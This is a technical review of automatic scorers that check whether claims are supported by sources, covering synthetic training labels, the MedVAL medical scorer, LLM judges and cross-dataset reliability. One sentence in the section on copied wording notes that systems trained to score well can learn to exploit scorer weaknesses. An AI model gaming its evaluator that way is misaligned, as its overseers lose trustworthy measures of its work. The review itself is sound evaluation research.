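AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, gives another estimate of what fine-tuning added. Ding and colleagues ran eight scorers on AttributionBench's test claims without training any of them on its labels, and the best AUROC on ExpertQA was 0.618. If the scores of supported and unsupported claims both follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC allows a balanced accuracy of about 58% at the ideal threshold, which matches the fine-tuned TRUE model's result. By the same conversion, the best fine-tuned model, at 62.1%, would have an AUROC of about 0.67.

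A fair estimate is that human labels, including the experts', have raised AUROC on ExpertQA from 0.62 to 0.67. The estimate is rough because it depends on the bell-curve assumption and compares the best scorer in one study with the best in another. At an AUROC of 0.67, the unsupported claim still gets the higher score in about a third of all pairs of supported and unsupported claims.

Newer models have done little better on ExpertQA. In *MiniCheck*'s 2024 tests, GPT-4 scored 59.2% balanced accuracy on it. In November 2026, the six leading systems that Hobbs and Hinson list from the benchmark's public leaderboard scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. On the search-engine claims, the best of those six reached 78.6%, up from GPT-4's 67.6%. The models tuned on AttributionBench in 2024 are therefore still about level with the best general checkers on experts' claims, though they were tested on a different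 and smaller sample.

The current systems also differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim as supported. Hobbs and Hinson's own product accepts 60.5% of ExpertQA's supported claims and rejects 59.5% of the unsupported ones. One of the commercial models inside it, used alone, accepts 70.1% and rejects 51.3%. Their balanced accuracies are within a percentage point of each other.

Neither better models nor training on thousands of labelled claims has raised balanced accuracy much above 60%, so part of the problem may lie in the labels or in the information given to the scorer. Li and colleagues traced about a quarter of the errors they examined to annotators having seen more than the model did, and training cannot supply that missing information.

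## Training on synthetic labels, and examples in the prompt

AttributionBench's training set contains 4,442 expert verdicts from ExpertQA. At two or three minutes per claim, the limit in ExpertQA's instructions, these would have taken specialists roughly 150 to 220 hours. Training on them and other human labels raised balanced accuracy on new ExpertQA claims by only about four points.

Several research groups have tried to train scorers without any expert labels. A language model can write a claim along with its evidence and then corrupt the evidence at a chosen point, so the dataset's builders already know the label. Putting a few worked examples in an LLM judge's prompt takes even less work, because it requires no training. With either method, experts only have to test the result.

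### Making support fail at a known point

*MiniCheck* has two recipes for making training examples with GPT-4. One starts from a claim:

1. A language model splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The claim and this document form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another version of the document without one of the sentences. One fact has now lost half its evidence, so the claim and this version form an unsupported example.

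If one of the facts is that baking soda raises the pH of acidic water, the two sentences might be "Baking soda is an alkali" and "Alkalis raise the pH of acidic water". A document without the second sentence still mentions baking soda and resembles the claim, so a model can't get the label right by matching words.

The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises parts of it to produce claims, the researchers remove sentences from the document, and GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining text still supports. These documents read more naturally, but the labels depend more on GPT-4's checks.

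Both recipes train models to apply a strict standard. If the sentence "Baking soda is an alkali" is missing, the example counts as unsupported, even though a chemist would supply that fact from memory.

The largest of the original MiniCheck models still matched GPT-4's accuracy across its benchmark. A later version has 7 billion parameters and, according to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), was trained on 14,000 examples from Adversarial NLI and 21,000 synthetic ones from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. People wrote the Adversarial NLI examples, so two-fifths of the training data is human-written, though not by experts in medicine or law.

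### MedVAL: labels from GPT-4o, tests by physicians

*Expert-level validation of AI-generated medical text with scalable language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedVAL, a method for training medical scorers. The scorer compares a source, such as the findings of a chest X-ray, with text a language model wrote from it, such as a summary. It lists the errors and gives the whole text a risk level from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk). Unlike an attribution scorer, it also counts omissions as errors.

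GPT-4o produces the training labels in two roles. As the writer, it receives a source and a randomly chosen level of damage, δ, which can be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. At the highest level, the prompt asks for errors that could lead to unsafe clinical decisions. Each damaged text has a clean counterpart, which is a human-written reference text if the dataset has one and GPT-4o's own version if not. As the grader, GPT-4o then judges both texts against the source. If it gives the clean text a grade of a and the damaged text a grade of b, the pair's consistency score is

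1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

The first two terms in the square brackets measure how far each grade is from the expected one, and the third does the same for the gap between the grades. Dividing by 6, the largest value the bracket can take, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Aali and colleagues keep pairs that score at least 0.9. If δ is 0.67 and the grades are 0 and 0.33, the pair scores 0.96 and is kept. If δ is 1 and the grades are the same, it scores 0.85 and is removed. The filter therefore allows a disagreement of one risk level. The scorer then trains on GPT-4o's grades, not on the levels of damage requested in the prompts.

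After filtering, 1,131 of the original 2,000 examples remained in the main training set. Physicians labelled none of these examples, but they helped define the risk levels and the kinds of damage. Three of the four training tasks also had human-written reference texts, so the method still depends on some human work.

Physicians' verdicts were used only for testing. Twelve physicians graded 840 texts from six tasks without being told that some errors were deliberate. Three of the tasks also appeared in training: answering questions about medication, shortening patients' queries and summarising X-ray findings. The scorers had not been trained on the other three: rewriting radiology conclusions for patients, translating hospital records into Spanish and turning conversations between doctors and patients into notes. The texts are publicly available as *MedVAL-Bench* (2026).

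More than one physician graded 90 of the texts. Their agreement was high overall (Krippendorff's alpha 0.85) but lower for patients' queries (0.56). On the same 90 texts, GPT-4o matched the physicians' consensus about as well as a randomly chosen physician did, allowing a margin of five F1 points.

### What the MedVAL gains consist of

After Aali and colleagues fine-tuned five models, the models' average macro-F1 over the four risk levels rose from 36.7% to 51.0%. The table also shows how well the models separated safe texts (levels 1 and 2) from unsafe ones (levels 3 and 4) before and after training.

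| Model | F1, four levels | Safe texts passed | Unsafe texts caught | Balanced accuracy | Kappa, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% → 42.9% | 9% → 92% | 96% → 56% | 52% → 74% | 0.04 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 46.5% | 67% → 79% | 65% → 79% | 66% → 79% | 0.32 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8% → 52.7% | 86% → 84% | 64% → 75% | 75% → 80% | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4% → 54.0% | 78% → 85% | 81% → 83% | 80% → 84% | 0.59 → 0.68 |
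| GPT-4o | 54.5% → 58.7% | 84% → 79% | 86% → 91% | 85% → 85% | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Average | 36.7% → 51.0% | 65% → 84% | 78% → 77% | 72% → 80% | 0.43 → 0.60 |

The columns for safe and unsafe texts reverse the labels that Aali and colleagues use. They define sensitivity as the share of unsafe texts caught, but their accuracy figures are consistent only if sensitivity is the share of safe texts passed. For the tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, they report a sensitivity of 0.919, a specificity of 0.560 and an accuracy of 0.760. Physicians called 55.6% of the texts safe, and 0.556 × 0.919 + 0.444 × 0.560 is 0.760. The printed definition would give an accuracy of 0.719. The same correction fits the other models. With the correction, the tuned 3B model catches 56% of unsafe texts rather than 92%.

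The kappas follow from these shares. Aali and colleagues chart a different kappa, for all four risk levels, but do not print its values.

F1 rose by an average of 14.3 points across the five models, but about 70% of the total gain came from the two Llama models. The smaller Llama model started at 12.8%, about what a model would score by answering "no risk" every time. The other three models gained an average of seven points.

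Some of the improvement clearly came from better separation of safe and unsafe texts. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini both passed more safe texts and caught more unsafe ones, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve. GPT-4o only became stricter, and its balanced accuracy stayed at 85%. None of the smaller models overtook it. The training seems mainly to have given the smaller models GPT-4o's ability to tell safe texts from unsafe ones.

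Another experiment supports this interpretation. Qwen3 4B's four-level F1 rose by only half a point when it trained on examples it had produced and graded itself, compared with ten points when GPT-4o produced and graded them. Filtering also helped Llama 3.2 3B, which reached 33.4% with GPT-4o's unfiltered examples and 42.9% with the filtered ones.

Aali and colleagues break the gains down by risk level but not by type of error. GPT-4o mini's F1 improved most at levels 2 and 3, by 14.5 and 13.2 points, and the line between safe and unsafe falls between these two levels. Fabricated claims were the most common error in the test, at 45.7%, followed by missing claims at 14.0%. The overall scores could therefore rise a good deal even if the models became no better at detecting missing claims.

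In one of the published examples, an X-ray report finds no sign of pneumonia, but the summary adds "Suggestive of pneumonia". It also places calcifications in the pulmonary artery instead of the aortic arch. The physician rated the summary high risk. GPT-4o rated it low risk before training, but afterwards rated it high risk and identified both errors.

### Nine examples in the prompt

Seo, Han and colleagues tested 12 general language models on 1,590 claims from 14 datasets, after removing ambiguous claims and correcting labels they considered wrong. They prompted each model with instructions alone, then with nine worked examples added. The examples contained three supported claims, three unsupported claims and three that contradicted the source, drawn from Adversarial NLI and synthetic data. Language models drafted the reasoning in the examples, and the researchers checked it.

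The examples in the prompt raised macro-F1 for every model but one. GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3 and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9. OpenAI's o1 did best, at 88.7, while the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 81.2. GPT-4o also improved with the original labels, from 76.8 to 83.3 on the 11 datasets that come from MiniCheck's benchmark, so the corrected labels do not explain the gains. The choice of examples mattered little, since GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine.

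This is a strong result for a method that needs no training, but it is less convincing on experts' claims. On the 86 claims from ExpertQA, the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 55.9 to 75.7 but lowered the scores of five of the 12 models, including o1, which fell from 83.8 to 79.4. With so few claims, drops of this size could easily be due to chance.

They also have a plausible explanation, since the examples seem to make models stricter. Seo, Han and colleagues had set some claims aside because the verdict depended on knowledge missing from the source. GPT-4o accepted 91% of these without the examples and 66% with them. ExpertQA's experts often accept such claims, so examples from a stricter dataset may make a good judge agree less with those experts. Nine examples labelled by a field's own experts might increase agreement, though Seo, Han and colleagues did not test this. Labelling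 them would take less than half an hour of expert time at ExpertQA's pace.

### Synthetic claims that need several steps

MiniCheck did much worse than the best models on two datasets whose claims require more complicated reasoning. It scored 59.3 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables, and 74.9 on Hover, which combines facts from several Wikipedia articles. With the nine examples, o1 scored 75.1 and 85.3.

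Seo, Han and colleagues made synthetic training data to address this weakness. A language model first extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, for instance that computers can execute programs, from the article on computers. It then generates a question about what a computer program is, finds the article on computer programs and answers from it. Repeating this several times produces a list of facts, each with its own source, and the model writes a claim that depends on all of them. To make an unsupported example, the researchers remove some of the sources or change a detail in the claim.

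Adding 25,200 synthetic examples to the 57,000 Adversarial NLI examples used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B raised macro-F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover. On the 11 datasets from MiniCheck's benchmark, the gain was only 0.3 points. The synthetic examples also made the training set larger, but a larger training set alone would probably have produced more even gains. Both Hover and the synthetic data use Wikipedia, which may have helped on Hover, but CoverBench improved even more.

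This kind of training could help with claims like the one about fetal death, whose evidence was split between two sources. It is unlikely to help with the swimming-pool claim, because no source in the example contained the missing chemistry.

### When the test resembles the training data

A test can overstate the benefit of synthetic training if its errors were generated the same way as the training errors. MedVAL has this problem because, although physicians graded the test texts, many of the errors in them came from the same four instructions for damaging text that produced the training errors. A model could learn the style of those errors and still miss the ones that language models make unprompted.

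Aali and colleagues acknowledge the concern but note that the models also improved on the three tasks absent from training, by an average of about 13 points of F1, as they did on the tasks used in training. But the damage instructions were the same for all six tasks, so this shows only that the models could handle new kinds of documents. A better check is MEDEC, a separate benchmark of errors in clinical notes. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy on it rose from 58.0% to 63.3%, and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%.

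*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* introduces CAQA, a dataset of about 161,000 examples with labels derived from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link pairs of things, such as a film and its director. The facts that answer a question form a supportive source. Deleting one of them makes the source partially supportive, replacing the answer makes it contradictory, and choosing unrelated facts makes it irrelevant. ChatGPT then turns each set of facts into a passage.

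Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, scored 0.41 on CAQA's test without training and 0.93 after training on about 137,000 of these examples. The trained model scored only 0.38 on 215 human-labelled examples from a different dataset, where an AttrScore version of Vicuna-13B, trained on other data, scored 0.36. Further training on a small number of human-labelled examples from that dataset raised the CAQA model's score to 0.52.

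The model evidently learned something from those few human labels that it had not learned from the synthetic examples. It may have learned only how the annotators used the four categories, but a scorer has to learn such conventions to agree with people.

### Cost and inherited errors

None of these studies trains the same model on equal numbers of expert and synthetic labels. MedVAL does not include a model trained on physicians' grades, and the CAQA experiment added human labels to the synthetic ones. In these experiments, synthetic labels were enough to bring a weak model close to its teacher, which accounts for most of the gain. It is still unknown whether expert labels could improve the model further.

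Cost will decide the choice for many developers. Putting worked examples in the prompt takes almost no preparation, but each check uses a large model and a longer prompt. Training a small model costs more at the start but much less per claim. The initial cost need not be high, since Seo, Han and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model in about five hours on eight graphics processors. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company may also prefer a small model it can run itself.

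The main risk is that the trained model reproduces its teacher's mistakes. At TREC, GPT-4o accepted more claims than the assessors did, and a checker trained on its verdicts could learn the same leniency. MedVAL's filter removes examples where GPT-4o's output as a grader clearly conflicts with its output as a writer, but it cannot remove a mistake that GPT-4o makes in both roles. For example, if GPT-4o wrongly treats two drugs as safe together, it may include that advice in a text meant to be harmless and then grade the text as harmless.

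Such mistakes can spread further, because developers also use small checkers to train the models that write answers. FENCE, a 2024 method that Seo, Han and colleagues describe, uses a small checker's explanations to correct false answers, then trains the answering model on both the original and corrected versions. Any mistake the checker learned from its teacher could therefore end up in the model's answers.

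## Does a scorer that works on one dataset work on the next?

Few teams have expert judgements of their own material, so most choose a scorer that did well on someone else's dataset. This is safe only if the best scorer on one dataset is also the best, or close to it, on the next.

### Eight scorers on the same four datasets

Ding and colleagues checked this with 1,610 test claims from the four AttributionBench datasets that also have training claims. Five of their eight scorers measure similarity: Jaccard similarity, two embedding models (MiniLM and MPNet), a fixed blend of word overlap and MiniLM similarity, and BERTScore. Two are entailment models, one trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and FEVER, a set of human-written claims to check against Wikipedia. The eighth is MiniCheck.

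To pass, a scorer had to stay within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four datasets. The table gives the AUROCs and includes a fifth dataset, HAGRID, for comparison.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
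| MPNet embeddings | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| Entailment (FEVER) | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

No scorer worked on both datasets. The MNLI model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but little better than guessing on LFQA. BERTScore came first on LFQA, although it was second from last on AttributedQA. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 were ranked in opposite orders on the two datasets (Kendall's tau = −0.64).

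Ding and colleagues attribute 61% of the variation in the four datasets' AUROCs to some datasets being harder than others. Another 35% comes from particular scorers suiting particular datasets. Only about 4% comes from some scorers being better than others in general, which is what people usually hope to learn from a benchmark. These shares are rough because they are based on only 32 AUROCs.

MiniCheck came fairly close to passing this strict test, and was never more than 0.058 behind the best scorer. Its gap on LFQA could be due to chance, because that dataset has only 168 test claims, but BERTScore was reliably better on Stanford-GenSearch.

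### Why the entailment model fails on LFQA

LFQA has long answers and long sources, but length appears to explain little of the MNLI model's 0.37 drop in AUROC between AttributedQA and LFQA. Ding and colleagues tested this in three ways. When they doubled the amount of text the model could read, from 256 to 512 tokens, its AUROC on LFQA stayed at 0.53. When they compared only claims with sources of 89 to 180 words, the model still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Finally, they compared short and long sources within a dataset, and the AUROC for long sources was 0.06 lower on LFQA and 0.09 lower on ExpertQA.

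Long answers alone can't be the cause, because the MNLI model slightly outperformed every other scorer on HAGRID, whose claims are about as long as LFQA's. Long evidence could still be part of the cause, since HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations and LFQA's sources average 321 words.

The failure is also specific to one model rather than general to entailment models. On LFQA, the FEVER model reached 0.720, and the TRUE model had a balanced accuracy of about 81% before any fine-tuning in tests by Li and colleagues.

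BERTScore may do well on LFQA because it detects which answers were written from source documents. Some of the dataset's answers come from models that were given documents, and others from models that were not. In the version of LFQA that Godbole and Jia use, people found 76% and 79% of claims unsupported for the two models without documents, but between 7% and 42% for the four systems with them. Answers written from documents tend to reuse their wording, so a similarity scorer can do well on LFQA without checking facts.

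That shortcut fails when supported and unsupported claims resemble the source equally. VitaminC is a fact-checking dataset of short, human-edited claims, in which a small edit can change the correct verdict. On 4,000 of its claims, the similarity scorers that Ding and colleagues tested had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.63, while the entailment models and MiniCheck had 0.81 to 0.89.

### The cost of choosing by average

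A team with no labels of its own might pick the scorer with the best average on published datasets. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by hiding each of the four datasets in turn, choosing the scorer with the highest average AUROC on the other three, and measuring how far it fell behind the best scorer on the hidden dataset. The choices below follow from their AUROCs.

| Hidden dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Loss |
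|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment (MNLI) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average loss is 0.172. Using the MNLI model on every dataset would have given a lower average loss, about 0.11, even though that model performs very poorly on LFQA. Choosing the scorer with the smallest worst-case loss on the three visible datasets led to the same four choices.

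Two of the four datasets account for most of the 0.172, so another set of datasets could easily give a very different figure. MiniCheck is also a better default than the rule's results suggest. Using it on all four datasets would have meant an average loss of 0.044, although a team could know that only after seeing all four results. Ding and colleagues ran the same scorers on eight more datasets, with 7,336 claims, which allows a fairer test. A team that had chosen MiniCheck after the first four would have lost an average of 0.015 on these eight, and 0.099 at worst. The MNLI model's AUROC ranged from 0.494 to 0.946 on the same datasets. MiniCheck's developers assembled the benchmark that the eight datasets come from, so they may suit it unusually well.

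Ding and colleagues recommend comparing the candidate scorers on a sample of labelled claims from the target dataset. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as the one on LFQA, but not to choose confidently between MiniCheck and BERTScore on Stanford-GenSearch. Labelling 200 claims would take seven to ten hours at the pace set for ExpertQA's experts.

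### A large language model as the judge

A large language model might avoid such collapses because it was trained on far more varied text than an entailment model. Ding and colleagues sampled 60 supported and 60 unsupported claims from each dataset and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to rate, from 0 to 1, how fully the evidence supported each claim.

| Dataset | Claims scored | AUROC | AUROC with missing scores set to 0.5 | Best of the eight other scorers |
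|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 101 of 120 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 105 of 120 | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 100 of 120 | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 102 of 120 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.618 |

Claude scored above chance on every dataset. Its lowest score was on ExpertQA, where it still did well above the best of the other scorers. However, that score comes from about 100 claims and has a margin of error of about 0.10, while the other scorers were tested on all 612 ExpertQA test claims. On LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, BERTScore did better than Claude at a hundredth of the cost. The LFQA comparison may put Claude at a slight disadvantage, because the prompt cut each source off at 1,500 characters (about 250 words), which is shorter than the average LFQA source.

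The missing scores are a more serious problem. Claude produced no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims, or 15%, and the saved data do not distinguish refusals from cut-off replies and technical errors. If these were mostly difficult claims, the AUROCs are too high. Setting the missing scores to 0.5 lowers the AUROCs by only two or three points, but that assumes Claude would have been undecided. In the unlikely worst case, where Claude ranked all 18 missing ExpertQA claims (out of 120) as wrongly as possible, its AUROC on that dataset would be only 0.51 to 0.53.

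In a separate test, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each gave yes-or-no verdicts on 160 claims, 40 from each dataset. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 between the two models but about 0.47 between the models and people. The models matched the human label on 93% and 88% of claims from AttributedQA, and on 58% and 63% of those from ExpertQA. On Stanford-GenSearch, the models agreed particularly closely with each other (kappa 0.90) but still differed from the annotators.

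A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first is right, although both models may sometimes be correct where the annotator overlooked something in the source.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

AUROC doesn't show whether a scorer's usual threshold suits a new dataset. Godbole and Jia looked at the scorers' verdicts instead. They used the development half of the MiniCheck benchmark and split one of its 11 datasets, RAGTruth, into its four original parts, which made 14 datasets. They tested five scorers, which were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck.

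The two best scorers, GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, have nearly the same average balanced accuracy (76.9% and 76.7%), but they often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both scorers called unsupported by the number that at least one of them did. If each flags 30 claims and they share 20, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine, and it was lowest where unsupported claims were rare. A developer who reads the flagged claims to find out what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the scorer.

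The two scorers also make different kinds of errors, and the balance changes from one dataset to the next.

| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo: supported accepted | GPT-4 Turbo: unsupported rejected | MiniCheck: supported accepted | MiniCheck: unsupported rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 68.5% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 66.8% |
| LFQA | 93.1% | 72.8% | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of interviews) | 96.3% | 40.7% | 91.6% | 52.5% |
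| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT's answers) | 74.4% | 85.5% | 64.7% | 90.7% |

On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck have balanced accuracies within a point of each other, though they tend to make opposite errors. MiniCheck catches more of the claims that experts reject, but it also rejects more of the claims they accept. The better choice depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm.

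GPT-4 Turbo's leniency also varies between datasets. It accepted 59% of the unsupported claims in the interview summaries but only about 15% of those in ChatGPT's answers, where it also rejected a quarter of the supported claims. Its error rates on one of these datasets would have been a poor predictor of those on the other. Estimates of a whole system's error rate also shift between datasets.

### Copied wording and paraphrase

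Part of the variation comes from how closely the claims follow the wording of their sources. Godbole and Jia measured this as the share of pairs of adjacent words in a claim that also occur in the source. If a claim copies a ten-word sentence but changes one word in the middle, seven of its nine word pairs still match, even if the changed word is a year and the change makes the claim false.

All five scorers were biased towards copied wording and against paraphrase. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with their sources. They also rejected supported claims more often when few word pairs matched. This bias fits AutoAIS's higher recall on ExpertQA's retrieve-and-read answers, and it could lead a developer to favour a system that copies its sources over one that paraphrases them.

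However, these comparisons involve different claims, and people may also find heavily paraphrased claims harder to judge. A cleaner test is to reword a text and score it again. The meaning should stay the same, so the score should too, and nobody has to label anything. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, did this with six scorers and human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, European human-rights judgments and computer-science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it, simplifying it or replacing words with synonyms.

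Scores from the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck changed very little under most of these edits. AlignScore, another trained checker, gave clearly lower scores to paraphrased and shortened summaries of the legal judgments. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a fault in some scorers, but the degree varies a lot between scorers and between kinds of text.

Mujahid and colleagues also report that most of the scorers, including MiniCheck, had trouble with negated summaries, in which GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning. But the scorers may have been right. In the paper's printed example, the original states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewritten version states that they do not, so a good scorer should give the rewritten version a lower score.

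*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad, 2024) compared harmless edits with corrections of actual errors and found that some scorers reacted more to the harmless edits. Adding sentences with no information to a summary could also raise the score it got from most scorers. Prompting ChatGPT for a verdict was the most robust method tested. Such weaknesses matter most when developers train a system to score well, because the system can learn to exploit them.

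### Evidence in separate chunks

Splitting a long source into chunks creates another difference between datasets. To isolate its effect, Godbole and Jia took only documents of more than 500 words and ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck twice on the same claims, once with the whole document and once with chunks of about 500 tokens.

| Dataset | Supported accepted, whole → chunks | Unsupported rejected, whole → chunks | Balanced accuracy, whole → chunks |
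|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| RAGTruth-Yelp (text written from business data) | 80.9% → 71.5% | 82.7% → 85.9% | 81.8% → 78.7% |
| ExpertQA | 65.2% → 58.4% | 58.7% → 62.7% | 61.9% → 60.5% |
| LFQA | 94.3% → 92.0% | 68.9% → 69.4% | 81.6% → 80.7% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 92.3% → 83.0% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 60.4% |

Chunking made the scorer stricter. The chunked version caught at least as many unsupported claims on all 12 datasets with documents long enough to chunk, but on WiCE it also rejected a further fifth of all supported claims. Elsewhere, balanced accuracy fell only slightly, and on the news summaries it rose.

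The lost claims are mostly those whose matching word pairs were spread over several chunks. For these claims, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. A scorer that reads in chunks is therefore a poor choice for systems that combine facts from distant parts of a document, even if it did well on datasets where one passage is enough to check a claim.

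Mujahid and colleagues found a related effect when they scored each summary sentence against the most similar source sentences. For the legal judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when they included the two sentences before and the two after each source sentence. People wrote these summaries, so the higher score is probably more accurate. But the experiment didn't include summaries known to be wrong, and the extra context might have raised their scores just as much.

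### A test that needs no human verdicts

Rewording a text can show that a scorer is unstable, but a scorer that gives every text the same score would pass that test, so one also has to check that scores fall when a text gets worse. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this without human verdicts. A language model paraphrases the known correct answer to a question, then replaces details in the paraphrase with plausible errors over four rounds, adding new errors each time. A good scorer should rank the resulting five versions from fewest errors to most.

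The test used 500 such answers, made from 100 questions that people had typed into Google. One group of scorers split each answer into separate facts and compared these with the correct answer. Their scores followed the intended order almost perfectly, with Kendall's taus between −0.94 and −0.96 (here −1 is ideal, because scores should fall as errors increase). Six language models that rated each whole answer from 1 to 5 got between −0.70 and −0.86. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was used in both approaches, and reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answer and an entailment model compared the facts.

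Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods with separate steps detect factual errors better than LLM judges. The test favours those methods, though, because each corrupted version of an answer contains more wrong details than the last, and a scorer that counts matching details measures almost exactly that. In one example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted versions change dates and other details but still name the British, and only the last names the Spanish. A judge that gave the first three similar marks would lose points for ranking, even though all three answer the question correctly.

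The errors may also differ from those that systems make unprompted. For 20 questions, two evaluators compared the corrupted answers with versions that an expert had written. They mostly found the two equally suitable, but their agreement was very low (kappa 0.11).

The method is still useful for a team with reliable answers in its own field and no budget for labelling. A scorer that can't detect errors planted in those answers is unlikely to detect subtler ones, so the team can drop it early. Gharsallah and colleagues suggest adding harmless rewrites as a control, which would also expose scorers that react to any change. Neither test can show whether a scorer agrees with the field's experts about what counts as supported.

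## Agreement in medicine, law and science

The field in which a scorer was tested is a poor guide to how well it will agree with experts, though a hospital or law firm with no expert labels of its own will probably look for a published study in its field. In medicine alone, some scorers agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, while in another study about half of the claims a scorer rejected were correct. The studies differ in what the scorer had to judge, what evidence it had and how many experts' judgements it was compared with.

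### Key facts in discharge summaries

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, tested a scorer on discharge summaries that AI systems had written from the records of 30 Stanford patients. For each patient, a senior physician read the original human-written summary and picked three facts that a good summary must include. One of these facts was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed from the right cheek. A "jury" of ten language models then voted on whether the AI-written summary included each fact.

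Here the expert supplies the claim and the generated text is the source, which reverses the usual roles. The source is short, and the question has a yes-or-no answer.

Seven physicians answered the same question for 60 summaries, and their majority verdict was the standard. The jury's kappa with that majority was 0.81 for summaries from a GPT-4o system and 0.75 for those from a DeepSeek-R1 system. Grolleau and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other six, to see how well a single physician would do. The average kappa was 0.67 on the GPT-4o summaries, so physicians disagreed fairly often even on this narrow question.

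The comparison slightly favours the jury, because it pools ten opinions and did better than any single model in it. Grolleau and colleagues decided in advance to count the jury as no worse than a physician if its kappa was at most ten points lower. The jury passed comfortably on the GPT-4o summaries. On the DeepSeek-R1 summaries its kappa was two points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 15 points higher. That range extends just past the ten-point limit, so the reported P value of less than 0.001 looks too small.

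The physicians judged only whether a fact was present. The jury also reported contradictions, at rates of 10% to 25% depending on the system, but the physicians did not check those verdicts.

### Answers to surgical patients

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied a virtual assistant that answers patients' questions about their operations at two Mayo Clinic sites. Physicians sorted 1,285 exchanges into four classes. The assistant answered 884 suitable questions properly and 324 badly. It correctly declined or redirected 44 messages outside its scope, such as questions about insurance, and wrongly engaged with another 33.

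Two physicians classified each exchange separately and settled any disagreement by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The LLM judge assigned the same class to 93.1% of exchanges (kappa 0.85). When the classes were merged into correct and incorrect, the judge identified 94.6% of the correct responses and 90.2% of the incorrect ones. No scorer has achieved similar rates on ExpertQA.

The judge's prompt turned the physicians' rules into a decision tree, with tie-breakers for difficult subjects such as wound drains and medication. The judge also received the guidance that the assistant had retrieved, and could draw on other approved clinical material. Before the test, Collaco and colleagues tried the judge on 132 questions that physicians had put to the assistant, and revised the rules after examining where it differed from the physicians. They then left the prompt unchanged for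 the real patients. The result is strong evidence that a judge can learn one team's standard, but weaker evidence about how it would perform at another hospital.

Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the answers and judged them, which raises the risk of shared mistakes. But it rejected more correct responses (50) than it accepted incorrect ones (35), so it was not lenient overall.

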